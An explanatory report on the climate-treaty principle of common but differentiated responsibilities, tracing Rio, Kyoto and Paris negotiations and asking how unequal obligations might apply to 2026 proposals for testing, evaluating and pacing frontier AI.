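# Common but differentiated responsibilities: the climate principle as a model for unequal obligations on AI

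## What the principle says and why it is raised for AI

Common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) is a principle of international environmental law under which all states share a duty to address a problem but have different obligations. In 1992, governments wrote it into the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development and the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015 both build on that convention. Any treaty rule that gives some parties lighter, later or better-funded obligations than others is a form of differentiation, and the climate treaties contain many such rules.

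In the autumn of 2026 politicians, scientists and the heads of AI companies asked for limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers in the United States build those systems first, Chinese developers follow some months later, and most countries have no developer close to that level. A limit with the same wording for everyone would affect countries very differently, and governments outside the United States have reason to ask what the limit is for. Climate policy has dealt with a similar dispute for more than thirty years. On 16 September 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as "three existential threats", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

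### The wording

Under Principle 7 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), "States have common but differentiated responsibilities" because of their "different contributions to global environmental degradation". Developed countries also acknowledge a responsibility of their own, because of the pressure their societies put on the environment and "the technologies and financial resources they command".

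The declaration guides states but does not bind them, while the climate convention is a binding treaty with different wording. Under Article 3.1 of the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, parties should protect the climate system in accordance with their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", so "the developed country Parties should take the lead".

The principle has four parts. "Common" means that every party has the duty, including poor ones. "Differentiated" means that the size or kind of each party's share can vary. "Respective capabilities" ties the share to what a state can do with its money, technology and institutions. "Taking the lead" obliges developed countries to act before they can expect others to. Galvao Ferreira, in *Common but Differentiated Responsibilities and Respective Capabilities*, observes that no climate treaty has ever listed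 the benchmarks for working out a country's fair share. States agree that the shares should differ but still argue about how.

One of those arguments stems from a difference between the two texts. Principle 7 bases countries' differing responsibilities on how much environmental damage each has caused, while Article 3.1 does not mention damage. In *Untangling the Gordian knot*, Rajamani (2026) attributes the omission to negotiators' greater caution about the terms of a treaty that would bind them. The United States proposed amendments to keep the principle from binding anyone and from applying outside the convention. The preamble to the UNFCCC notes that developed countries produced the largest share of past and current emissions, but Rajamani writes that the drafters deliberately did not link that fact to responsibility. A government could therefore accept the principle and still deny that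 it owed anything for its past emissions.

In an advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, held that a fair distribution of burdens takes into account historical and current contributions to emissions, along with present capabilities and national circumstances. The judges treated the principle as a guide for interpreting treaties and customary environmental law, not as a source of new obligations, and they did not settle whether it is a binding rule of customary law. So nobody can derive duties about AI from it, and states that wanted unequal obligations on AI would have to negotiate them.

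The court also considered which states belong in which group. In the judges' view, a state's status as developed or developing can change, and some states that have progressed considerably since 1992 now form a group between the developed states and the least developed countries. Some of them now emit a great deal and have the means to do something about it. Judge Xue, in a separate opinion, counted 110 states in this middle group, compared with 40 developed states and 44 least developed countries. She objected that the treaties give neither criteria nor a legal basis for the group. Rajamani answers that they give no criteria for the older categories either, since countries largely chose their own category.

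Governments and scholars justify unequal burdens by past contribution, ability and need. The argument from past contribution is that those who did most to cause a harm owe most towards dealing with it. According to figures in the court's opinion, developed countries produced 57 per cent of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, while the least developed countries produced 0.4 per cent. The argument from ability is that a state with more money and technology should do more because it can. The argument from need is that a country whose people are still poor has a claim to develop that a common rule should not override.

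### Between equal treatment and charity

Treaty parties are ordinarily formally equal, meaning that each accepts the same obligations and can expect the others to meet them too. CBDR drops this reciprocity, which is a large part of why some governments have tried to limit its legal effect. The parties are still equal in that they all belong to the treaty and carry the underlying duty.

The principle differs from charity, which a donor is free to withhold and for which the recipient owes nothing back. In Principle 7 the developed countries acknowledge a responsibility that other states can hold them to, at least politically. Poorer states have duties too. Judges Bhandari and Cleveland warned in a joint declaration attached to the 2025 opinion that differentiation is not a "get-out-of-jail card".

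### Four ways to differentiate

Drafters can make burdens unequal in several ways, and the choice decides how much a favoured state still has to do.

The bluntest form of differentiation is to give parties different core duties. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, set emission targets for a list of developed countries and none for the rest. A milder form is a later start, where everyone has the same duty but some parties get more time. The parties to the Paris Agreement, for instance, accept that emissions will take longer to peak in developing countries.

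Drafters can also let each state choose its own level of commitment. Under the Paris Agreement, every party writes its own climate pledge, known as a nationally determined contribution, an arrangement Galvao Ferreira calls self-differentiation. Parties must report regularly on their progress, but no mechanism reviews whether any one country's pledge is adequate or fair. Finally, a treaty can give every party the same duty and have richer parties supply money, technology or training to those that could not otherwise meet it. A single treaty can combine these methods, as the Paris Agreement does.

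Suppose a treaty required AI developers to test models for dangerous capabilities before release. States' obligations could differ in four ways. With a different core duty, only developers in listed states would have to test. With a later start, developers elsewhere would also have to test, but only from, say, 2030. With a self-chosen level, each government would decide which models were dangerous enough to need testing. With help, every developer would have to test from the first day, and richer states would pay for laboratories and staff where these were missing. Help is the only one of the four that, used alone, would allow no developer to release a dangerous model untested.

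### The AI obligations under discussion

A leading state here is one whose developers build frontier AI first, which at the end of 2026 means the United States. A trailing state is any state whose developers are behind. That covers nearly every country, so we also use the narrower term near-frontier state for a trailing state whose developers are months rather than many years behind the leader.

China is the clear example. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind American ones, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not follow the Americans so closely. They follow through methods such as distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and reusing efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proven. These estimates are rough, but a gap of many years would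 be hard to reconcile with them.

The proposals of late 2026 contain four main kinds of obligation: testing before release, outside evaluation, incident reporting, and limits on the pace or scale of training.

Alexander Stubb, President of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, Prime Minister of Norway, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. Its 22 signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. They ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems pass certain capability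 thresholds.

The signatories say little about inequality. They want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and they want countries in every region to have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. These measures would help countries meet the same duty, and the call gives no country a lighter rule or a later date. It is not binding and sets no thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. The absence of the leading AI state and its closest follower makes the breadth of the list less impressive than it looks.

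Reporting came up again on 13 October, when about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter calling for an international body to oversee containment standards and keep a registry of significant security incidents, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Containment here means isolating a model from outside networks.

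Calls to limit the pace of AI development have come to a surprising degree from the companies themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, wrote: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He argued that work on preventing harm needs time to catch up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) sets out his principles for legislation.

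Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists five, all for companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers would assess risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they first use it internally, as well as before general release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government bodies or accredited third parties would test and audit models, and the authorities could block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk to society was unacceptable.
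- Independent evaluators would work with access close to that of an employee.
- Developers would wait some 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The wait would give human researchers time to study the new model and would stand in the way of AI systems improving their own successors without people involved.
- Models that reach a given level of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security, and the authorities could halt training or deployment if they did not.

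Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its own next model from November to January 2027 and began trying out a much shorter wait of 14 days. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI went beyond the pace of development on the same day, arguing for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that there had been no new legislation in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay.

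Amodei's principles are proposals for the US Congress, so obligations between states become an issue only if the United States asks others to accept similar limits. Analysts disagree about whether it needs to. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* for the AI Futures Project, thinks an international agreement is likely necessary, because getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down alone and probably keep its lead. If American laboratories held new models back for six months, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new models to learn from. Each step up in capability also multiplies the computing power required, so giving up a good share of that power would shrink the lead less than one might expect. The more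 of ChinaTalk's argument is right, the less the leading state needs to offer others in return for joining.

### The containment charge

The containment charge is the claim that limits on frontier AI serve to keep trailing states behind. Its proponents say the leading countries began warning about the dangers of the race when stopping it would keep them ahead.

Advocates of pacing have given the charge some support. In the essay where he asks for a slower frontier, Amodei also supports three bills that would tighten American restrictions on exports of advanced technology such as AI chips. He also writes, in a passage that Lifland quotes, that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland would try hard for an agreement with China first, but if that failed and the Chinese leadership seemed set on racing, his fallback includes "various strategies to slow down China". A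 reader in Beijing could reasonably connect these things. Even ChinaTalk's finding that restraint is compatible with the American lead, which is meant to reassure people in Washington, would sound quite different in Beijing.

The limits that Amodei proposes would fall first on American companies, and Anthropic has already delayed its own work, in a race where by his account the American developers "are rarely more than a few months apart". This is evidence against the view that the limits are meant to hold others down. But a rule can keep trailing states behind whatever its purpose. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's council on science and technology, makes the domestic version of the complaint when he calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture": large laboratories can absorb fixed compliance costs that small firms cannot. Much the same argument applies to countries whose AI industry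 is young.

The suspicion is also much older than AI. The governments at Rio agreed in Principle 11 that some countries' environmental standards may impose an "unwarranted economic and social cost" on others. Rio's Principle 12 and Article 3.5 of the climate convention both contain warnings against measures that amount to a "disguised restriction on international trade". So the states that adopted CBDR already had something like the containment charge in mind, but about trade rather than AI. In 2023 China raised a related point about AI when its vice minister of technology, Wu Zhaohui, told the AI summit at Bletchley in Britain that every country has a right to use AI "regardless of size or strength", as Courthouse News reported.

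CBDR suggests a reply to the containment charge. If the leading state accepted the heaviest limits, accepted them first and paid for part of what it asked of others, it would be harder to claim that its limits were meant to contain other states. This might not satisfy a government whose real complaint is that another state is ahead. Lighter rules could also create a loophole, depending on who gets them. Exempting a country with no frontier developer would change little for now. But a state six or seven months behind the frontier could use a one-year exemption to pass the level at which the leader had stopped, unless its developers depended so heavily on the leader that they slowed down as well.

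## Kyoto: binding limits for listed countries only

The Kyoto Protocol set legally binding emission targets only for listed industrialised countries. China had no limit, and its carbon dioxide emissions have more than tripled since. People who worry about unequal rules on AI have a similar concern, that a fast follower would have lighter obligations than the leader. Kyoto provides evidence on how such an exemption comes about, what political problems it causes and how much harm it does.

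### Annexes I and II

The exemption began with two lists annexed to the 1992 climate convention. Annex I named the industrialised countries, which were the members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, plus Russia, Ukraine and other former Eastern bloc countries, known in the climate treaties as economies in transition. Annex II named only the OECD members. Annex I countries had to adopt policies to limit their emissions, with the aim of returning to 1990 levels by 2000. Annex II countries also had to help pay developing countries' costs. Non-Annex I countries had only the duties that applied to all parties, such as reporting emissions and running national climate programmes.

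The convention contains no test for deciding which countries belong on which list. Annex I broadly matched OECD membership at the time, but Rajamani notes that countries put themselves on it. Singapore, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates therefore had the same status as Bangladesh and Mali. Mexico joined the OECD in 1994 and South Korea in 1996, and both stayed off Annex I. Turkey, an OECD member that was on both lists, asked to be taken off.

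A country could volunteer for Annex I duties by notifying the UN. Depledge (2000), in *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol*, names Monaco, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Slovenia among those that did. The convention scheduled a review of the lists for 1998 at the latest, but any change needed the approval of the country concerned. The treaty therefore had no graduation rule, which would move a state into a more demanding category when it passed a stated threshold. A non-Annex I country could become rich, or become the world's largest emitter, and remain outside Annex I.

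### The Berlin Mandate

In the spring of 1995, the parties to the convention met in Berlin, concluded that the aim of returning to 1990 levels was not adequate, and agreed to negotiate a protocol by 1997. Their decision, known as the Berlin Mandate, appears in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on Its First Session* (1995). Under the mandate, negotiators were to set numerical limits for Annex I countries by dates such as 2005, 2010 and 2020, but "not introduce any new commitments" for other countries. Those countries would only reaffirm their existing general duties and continue carrying them out.

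According to India Water Portal's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change COP-1*, developing countries had argued in Berlin that Annex I countries were responsible for climate change, that their own priority was to end poverty, and that they had less money to pay for cuts. These arguments correspond to the three justifications for unequal burdens: past contribution, need and ability. The mandate accepted most of this, repeating the convention's words on past and current emissions and noting that emissions per person in developing countries were still relatively low.

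The same paragraph of the mandate says that the developing countries' share of world emissions "will grow to meet their social and development needs". So the governments in Berlin foresaw the growth that critics later held against Kyoto, and they regarded it as legitimate. But they did not set a level of income or emissions at which a growing country would have to accept a limit. The mandate set the terms for one round of talks and did not promise a permanent exemption, but those terms proved very hard to reopen.

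### How the targets were set

Within Annex I, governments argued for two years over whether everyone should make the same percentage cut. The EU, the United States and the developing countries at first wanted a uniform target. Australia, Iceland, Japan, Norway and Switzerland wanted different targets for different countries, and most of them brought criteria. Depledge, whose history the chairman of the talks reviewed before publication, describes the criteria in some detail:

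- Australia wanted weaker targets for countries with fast-growing populations and with exports that took a lot of fossil fuel to produce.
- Norway and Iceland wanted tougher targets for countries with high emissions per person or per unit of GDP, and weaker ones for countries that already got much of their energy from renewable sources.
- Switzerland wanted targets based on emissions per person.
- Japan wanted each country to choose between a target for emissions per person and a target for total emissions.

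These criteria favoured Australia, which had a growing population and exported energy-intensive goods, and Norway and Iceland, which ran largely on hydropower and, in Iceland's case, geothermal heat. There was a reasonable argument for each indicator. For example, a country that has already switched to clean power has fewer cheap ways left to cut its emissions. But each government could calculate its own target under any formula before agreeing to it, which made agreement unlikely.

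The EU's position was also awkward, because it opposed different targets for different Annex I countries while planning to divide its own collective cut unevenly among its 15 members. Countries such as Luxembourg would cut emissions by up to 30 per cent, while countries such as Portugal could increase them by up to 40 per cent. The EU defended its position by saying that agreeing on shares had been hard even among 15 closely linked states. Australia then proposed national targets ranging from a 30 per cent cut to a 40 per cent increase, which Depledge calls "an obvious riposte".

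By the summer of 1997, Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the talks, had concluded that countries would have to negotiate their own targets. The conference in Kyoto opened on 1 December with no targets agreed. On 8 December Estrada gave the Annex I countries until 3 p.m. the next day to submit theirs, and warned them, "It is not going to be an ambitious approach". No new official figures arrived, so he issued a list that he and the secretariat had already drafted.

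Estrada based his draft targets on earlier pledges and on what he had heard about governments' latest positions. He gave the EU a cut of 8 per cent because that was about halfway between its own proposal of 15 per cent and the American proposal of no change from 1990. He put Japan just below the United States. Iceland could increase its emissions by 10 per cent because its economy was small and its starting level low. After ministers came to see him, he left the column of targets blank in the next draft, and near the end of the last session he invited delegations to bring their final numbers to the podium. The secretariat typed them in, and the conference adopted them without debate, though Iceland complained that its target was unattainable and Luxembourg requested a footnote.

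| Party | Own proposal | Estrada's list, 9 December 1997 | Adopted target |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | −15% | −8% | −8% |
| United States | 0% | −5% | −7% |
| Japan | −5% | −4.5% | −6% |
| Canada | −3% | −5% | −6% |
| Russia | 0% | −5% | 0% |
| New Zealand | −5% | 0% | 0% |
| Australia | none submitted | +5% | +8% |

The figures are changes from 1990 levels, and the adopted targets apply to average emissions over 2008 to 2012. The EU and Japan made their proposals for three gases, but the protocol covers six, so the proposals are not strictly comparable with the other figures. All but nine of the adopted targets matched Estrada's list. Together, the adopted targets amounted to a cut of 5.2 per cent, and the protocol listed them in its Annex B.

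The procedure can be defended on the ground that a government may be willing to ratify a target it has agreed to, and Depledge reports that the governments Estrada consulted refused to leave Kyoto without knowing their own numbers. But it rewarded hard bargaining. Russia got a five-point concession after industrial collapse had already taken its emissions far below the 1990 level, and Australia was allowed an eight per cent increase. Neither target reflects past contribution, ability or need, so CBDR explains the line between Annex B and other countries much better than it explains the targets within Annex B.

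### Brazil's proposal

One government, Brazil, did propose deriving the targets from the principle. In May 1997 it suggested that Annex I countries should together cut their emissions by 30 per cent by 2020, and that each country's share should depend on how much it had contributed to the rise in atmospheric greenhouse gases.

Unlike the other formulas, this one counts past emissions as well as current ones. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, so warming depends much more on the accumulated stock than on a single year's emissions. If two countries each emit 100 million tonnes a year, but one has done so for a century and the other for 20 years, a formula based on current emissions treats them alike. Under a cumulative formula, the older emitter would have to make about five-sixths of their joint cut, because it has put five times as much into the atmosphere, ignoring the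 part that oceans and forests have absorbed. Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, would do worse under such a rule than Japan, which industrialised later.

The proposal would also have required Annex I countries that missed their targets to pay a penalty into a clean development fund. Negotiators turned this idea into the Clean Development Mechanism, which let rich countries earn credits by paying for emissions cuts in poorer ones. The parties sent the proposal's formula to the convention's scientific advisory body for further study, and no climate treaty has used it.

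Unlike the bargaining in Kyoto, Brazil's formula would have produced results that anyone could check, and a country's share would have changed as its contribution changed. If applied to every country, it would eventually have given China a large share without renegotiating a list. But the calculation needs emission records going back many decades, and someone has to choose the year in which responsibility starts. That choice is difficult because a country that burned coal in 1890 did so before governments knew of the harm. The United States had also refused to accept historical responsibility in the convention five years earlier, and a target calculated from past emissions would have implied that it had such responsibility.

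### Attempts to include developing countries

Early in 1997, despite the Berlin Mandate, the United States proposed that the parties agree by 2005 on binding emission limits for all countries, with a mechanism that would apply stricter obligations automatically "based upon agreed criteria". Delegates called this "evolution"; the term in this report is "graduation". The proposal appeared in the negotiating text of April 1997, which compiled governments' submissions. Estrada judged that it fell outside the mandate, so he left it out of the consolidated draft he issued in October and referred it to the full conference.

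New Zealand tried again in Kyoto on 5 December. Under its plan, the parties would hold a review from 1998 to 2002 and set binding commitments for the period after about 2014, with an exemption for the least developed countries. This would have given China and India about 17 years' notice. Depledge counted 46 speeches in response, most of them strongly opposed and from non-Annex I countries, and the conference never formally returned to the idea.

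Even voluntary targets for developing countries failed to win agreement. Estrada drafted an article that would have let a developing country volunteer for an emission target, with a base year and level that suited it. The G-77 and China, the developing countries' negotiating group, asked for it to be deleted. Argentina supported the article, while Mexico and South Korea objected when the EU named them as suitable candidates. In the final session, 14 speakers were broadly against the article and 13 broadly in favour. One of those in favour spoke for the 36 members of the Alliance of Small Island States, which had the most to lose from rising seas. Estrada declared that there was no consensus and removed the article.

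The opponents had a reason to object, since a voluntary target invites pressure on countries that have not volunteered. When the talk turned to graduation, the chairman of the island states explained that others had used his group's original idea in ways the group had not intended. But the count of speakers on each side shows that the developing countries disagreed among themselves, and that a good number would have kept the voluntary option.

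The list's legal form also made it hard to add countries. Estrada had wanted to put the targets in an "attachment" that would change automatically whenever a new country joined. Delegates feared that their commitments might be altered without their consent, so the list became an ordinary annex, which the parties can change only through a formal amendment. Belarus was not in Annex B because it was not yet a party to the convention in 1997. It later asked for a target, and in 2006 the parties adopted an amendment to add it, but too few of them ratified the amendment for it to enter into force.

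### The Senate vote and Canada's exit

On 25 July 1997, more than four months before Kyoto, the US Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution by 95 votes to none. It advised the president not to sign any protocol that set new limits for Annex I countries unless it also set new, scheduled commitments for developing countries within the same period. It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. Ratifying a treaty requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The negotiators' mandate forbade new commitments for developing countries, so a protocol that followed it could not meet the Senate's conditions.

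The American delegation still agreed to a 7 per cent cut, after Vice-President Al Gore flew in and told it to show flexibility. President Clinton's government signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it, citing the cost to the economy and the exemption of countries such as China and India.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the exemption. Senators who disliked the cost of emission cuts had an obvious reason to talk about China instead, and the resolution's second condition would have given them grounds to reject a treaty that included Chinese targets. The United States has since left the Paris Agreement twice, even though that agreement requires all parties to submit pledges. So the exemption was probably not enough on its own. But it made opposition to the treaty respectable and united senators who otherwise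 disagreed about climate policy, none of whom voted for the position the US government had accepted in Berlin.

The American refusal almost stopped the protocol from taking effect. It could enter into force only once it had been ratified by Annex I countries that together produced at least 55 per cent of the group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Without the United States, they could reach that share only if Russia ratified. Russia did so in late 2004, and the protocol took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after it was adopted.

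Canada ratified the protocol in 2002 with a target of 6 per cent below 1990 levels, but its emissions rose. In December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that it would withdraw. He argued that the protocol could not work without covering the two largest emitters, the United States and China, and that complying would cost Canada about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect a year later, just before the first commitment period ended. Here too, the government complaining about fairness was about to miss its target. Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol but declined to take on targets for the second period, from 2013 to 2020.

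### China's growth outside the limits

In 1990, the convention's base year, China emitted 11.1 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide, according to chinadata.live's *CO2 Emissions*, which republishes figures from the Global Carbon Project and the International Energy Agency. That was less than half the American share of 23.1 per cent (The Geography of Transport Systems, *Carbon Emissions by Country, 1965-2020*). By 1996 China's share had reached 14.6 per cent. In 1997, the year of Kyoto, its emissions rose only slightly, to 3.48 billion tonnes, so its share was between 14 and 15 per cent.

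China accounts for 32 per cent of the world's fossil carbon dioxide emissions in 2026, the United States 13 per cent, India 8, the EU 6 and Japan 2.5, according to the latest Global Carbon Budget, an annual count by an international group of scientists (CSIRO, *Global carbon budget*, 2026). Kyoto never limited the emissions of China, India or the United States, which together produce more than half of the total.

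China's 32 per cent share is about 12.2 billion tonnes, five times as much as in 1990. The world total rose from 22.3 to 38.2 billion tonnes over the same period, so China accounts for roughly 60 per cent of the increase. A treaty that cut its members' emissions by a few per cent could not have offset growth on this scale, even with full compliance.

A Kyoto target might not have prevented the growth in China's emissions. Russia's example suggests that China would have accepted only a target that left plenty of room for its emissions to rise. China has also since acted without a binding limit. CSIRO expects China's emissions to fall by 0.9 per cent in 2026, and Europa Press' *Las emisiones de CO2 de combustibles fósiles caerán un 0,4% en 2026* (2026) reports that China accounts for half of the emissions that the world now avoids through renewable energy and electric vehicles. But the expected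 drop comes nearly three decades after Kyoto, and most of the carbon dioxide emitted in the meantime is still in the air or the oceans.

### Compliance and surplus allowances

All 36 countries that took part fully in the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period, from 2008 to 2012, complied with their targets. Only nine emitted more than their targets allowed, and they made up the difference by buying allowances or credits from elsewhere. These findings come from *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016), which used the final emission inventories and records of traded allowances.

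Together, the countries with binding limits emitted about 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year less than they were allowed. But Shishlov and colleagues attribute about 2.2 billion tonnes of that to what critics call hot air. Russia, Ukraine and their neighbours had targets measured from 1990, and their heavy industry collapsed with the Soviet economy soon afterwards. This left them with allowances for emissions they would not have produced anyway, and they could sell those allowances to countries that were over their limits.

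According to the same study, if the United States and Canada had stayed in, their emissions would have used up about 1 billion tonnes of the surplus, and the group would still have complied. Even with the United States on board, the limits adopted in Kyoto were so loose that the members could have met them collectively without much extra effort. The Russian concession of December 1997 was part of the reason. Perfect compliance is weak evidence of a treaty's success when the parties have written their own targets.

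### Whether Kyoto reduced emissions

Measuring the protocol's effect requires an estimate of what the same countries would have emitted without it. Economists have tried to estimate this with synthetic controls. They average the emissions of countries that had no target, weighted so that the average closely tracks a Kyoto country's emissions in the years before the treaty. If the Kyoto country's emissions later fall below that average, the gap is the estimated effect.

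Almer and Winkler (2017), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, applied the method to major emitters with binding targets and found very little evidence that the targets had reduced their carbon dioxide emissions. Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto Protocol: Empirical Evidence of a Hidden Success*, used a generalised form of the method to estimate the effect on the ratifying countries as a group. She found that their greenhouse gas emissions were about 7 per cent lower than they would have been without Kyoto.

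The two findings conflict less than they seem to. An effect of 7 per cent is small compared with the normal variation in one country's emissions, which change with the weather, the price of gas and the economy. A study that tests countries one at a time can easily miss an effect that an average over many countries can reveal. But that average can also include the effects of other things the ratifying countries had in common, such as EU energy policy.

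Both studies also assume that the treaty did not affect emissions in the comparison countries. If Kyoto caused factories to move from Europe to countries without limits, it raised emissions there and made the twin's emissions too high. The estimated effect would then include some emissions that had only moved to other countries. The treaty seems to have reduced emissions among the members modestly, by somewhere between nothing and 7 per cent.

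### Carbon leakage

Carbon leakage occurs when emissions limits in some countries cause emissions to rise in countries without limits. It can happen through trade, when production moves or when importers switch suppliers, and through fuel markets, when lower demand in one place makes coal and oil cheaper in another.

Aichele and Felbermayr (2015), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, measured leakage through trade. They estimated the carbon dioxide emitted in making the goods that pairs of countries traded, including the materials and parts bought from third countries. They compared how this changed when one country in the pair had a Kyoto commitment and the other did not. Commitments raised the carbon content of a country's imports from uncommitted countries by around 8 per cent, and made those imports about 3 per cent more carbon-intensive. Because they compared the same pairs over time, permanent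 differences between countries, such as China's reliance on coal, cannot explain the result. The effect of China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 is harder to rule out, because it increased Chinese exports while Kyoto countries were ratifying.

An 8 per cent rise in imported carbon is leakage, but it explains only a small part of the growth in China's emissions. The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *Carbon dioxide* puts China's share of world emissions in 2019 at 31 per cent counting what it emitted on its own territory, and 27 per cent counting the emissions behind what its people consumed. The difference, about an eighth of China's emissions, covers trade with every country, including the United States, which had no Kyoto limit. Most of the growth came from China's own building, industry and consumption, and would have happened without Kyoto.

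Limits in Europe and Japan pushed some emissions into exempt countries. The exemption's much larger effect was to leave the countries where emissions would grow most without binding limits.

### How the lists shaped the negotiations

The lists also affected how countries behaved towards each other. Castro, Hörnlein and Michaelowa (2014), in *Constructed Peer Groups and Path Dependence in International Organizations*, used records of what governments said in the climate talks to study who sided with whom. They found that differences in income, emissions and exposure to climate damage explained some of the alliances, but that the division between Annex I and non-Annex I had a separate influence. Countries on the same side of the division came to negotiate as peers, even where they had little else in common.

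This kind of evidence cannot fully separate the effect of the lists from that of older loyalties. The G-77 dates from 1964, long before the climate convention, and its members might have stuck together without any annex. But the lists gave them an exemption to protect. South Korea, by then an OECD member, and Saudi Arabia both had a direct interest in staying out of Annex I. Small island states had the opposite interest, because they needed all large emitters to accept limits. Yet they all shared the exemption, which would be weaker if any one member gave it up. In Kyoto this was enough to defeat an article that imposed no obligations on anyone.

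### The case for the lists

The division made sense in 1992. The United States had about twice China's share of world emissions and less than a quarter of its population, so an average American emitted roughly nine times as much carbon dioxide as an average Chinese person. Most of the poorer countries also lacked the data to take on a binding percentage limit, such as 5 per cent below their 1990 emissions. While revising the article on voluntary targets, Estrada and the secretariat realised that most non-Annex I countries could not have supplied an emission inventory for 1990, because they were not compiling them then.

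Kyoto's defenders add that its critics compare it with a treaty that countries would not have agreed to. The developing countries were a large majority in a process that works by consensus. They had secured the exemption in Berlin as a condition for any negotiation, and they turned down New Zealand's offer of a 17-year delay. The realistic alternative was no limits for any country. Compared with that, Kyoto did some good by producing national inventories, a working market in emission allowances and perhaps a 7 per cent reduction in emissions among its members.

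This defence is strong for India or Ethiopia but weak for Singapore or the Gulf monarchies, which were already rich when the lists were drawn up. It also justifies the 1992 lists much better than it justifies the rule that no country could be moved without its consent. A defender can fairly reply that automatic graduation was not available either, since the American proposal for it failed along with the rest. But the consent rule did more harm every year, as more of the world's emissions came from countries that had no reason to volunteer. In the three decades since Kyoto, Annex I has gained only Malta and Cyprus, both of which asked to join after entering the EU.

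## Paris: pledges that each country sets for itself

The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires every party to submit a climate pledge and lets each one decide what to put in it. The agreement kept CBDR as a principle but, unlike Kyoto, has no list of countries with targets. This allowed China, India and the United States to accept the same kind of obligations, which they never did under Kyoto, but the parties had to give up setting each other's targets.

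### From Copenhagen to Paris

In December 2009 governments met in Copenhagen to agree on what would follow Kyoto's first commitment period, but they failed to produce a treaty. The leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa instead negotiated a short political text, the Copenhagen Accord. Several countries, including Bolivia, Sudan and Venezuela, refused to adopt it, so the conference only took note of it. The accord formally kept the old division, with one table for the emission targets of Annex I countries and another for the actions of developing countries, but it asked governments in both groups to submit their own figures for 2020.

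The United States offered to cut its total emissions by about 17 per cent from 2005 levels. China offered to cut the carbon dioxide it emitted per unit of GDP by 40 to 45 per cent over the same period. China's pledge left a lot of room for its total emissions to grow. If an economy triples in size while its emissions per unit of GDP fall by 45 per cent, its total emissions still rise by 65 per cent. But in Kyoto developing countries had defeated even an article that would have let them volunteer for a target, and now the largest of them had put numbers on record. A year later, in Cancún, the parties brought these pledges into the convention's process.

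In Durban in December 2011, countries agreed to negotiate a new deal by 2015. The decision, as quoted in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), called for an outcome with legal force "applicable to all Parties". The Berlin Mandate had ruled out new commitments for countries outside Annex I. The Durban decision ended that protection but left open how much countries' obligations would differ. It does not mention CBDR or equity. The United States and other developed countries feared that mentioning them would bring back the two lists. But the decision placed the new deal "under the Convention", and India and others argued that the convention's principles therefore applied.

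Two years later, in Warsaw, the parties asked all countries to prepare "intended nationally determined contributions". They chose the word "contributions" because some developing countries would not accept "commitments" for themselves.

In November 2014 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their countries' next climate targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut its emissions to 26 to 28 per cent below 2005 levels by 2025, and China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030. The two presidents also wanted the Paris deal to reflect common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities "in light of different national circumstances", a phrase added to the convention's formula. Badanova (2025), a Ukrainian scholar of energy and climate law, cites Rajamani's account of the added phrase as a compromise between the two governments. China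 kept the principle, while the United States got a qualification that ties each country's responsibilities to its circumstances, which can change.

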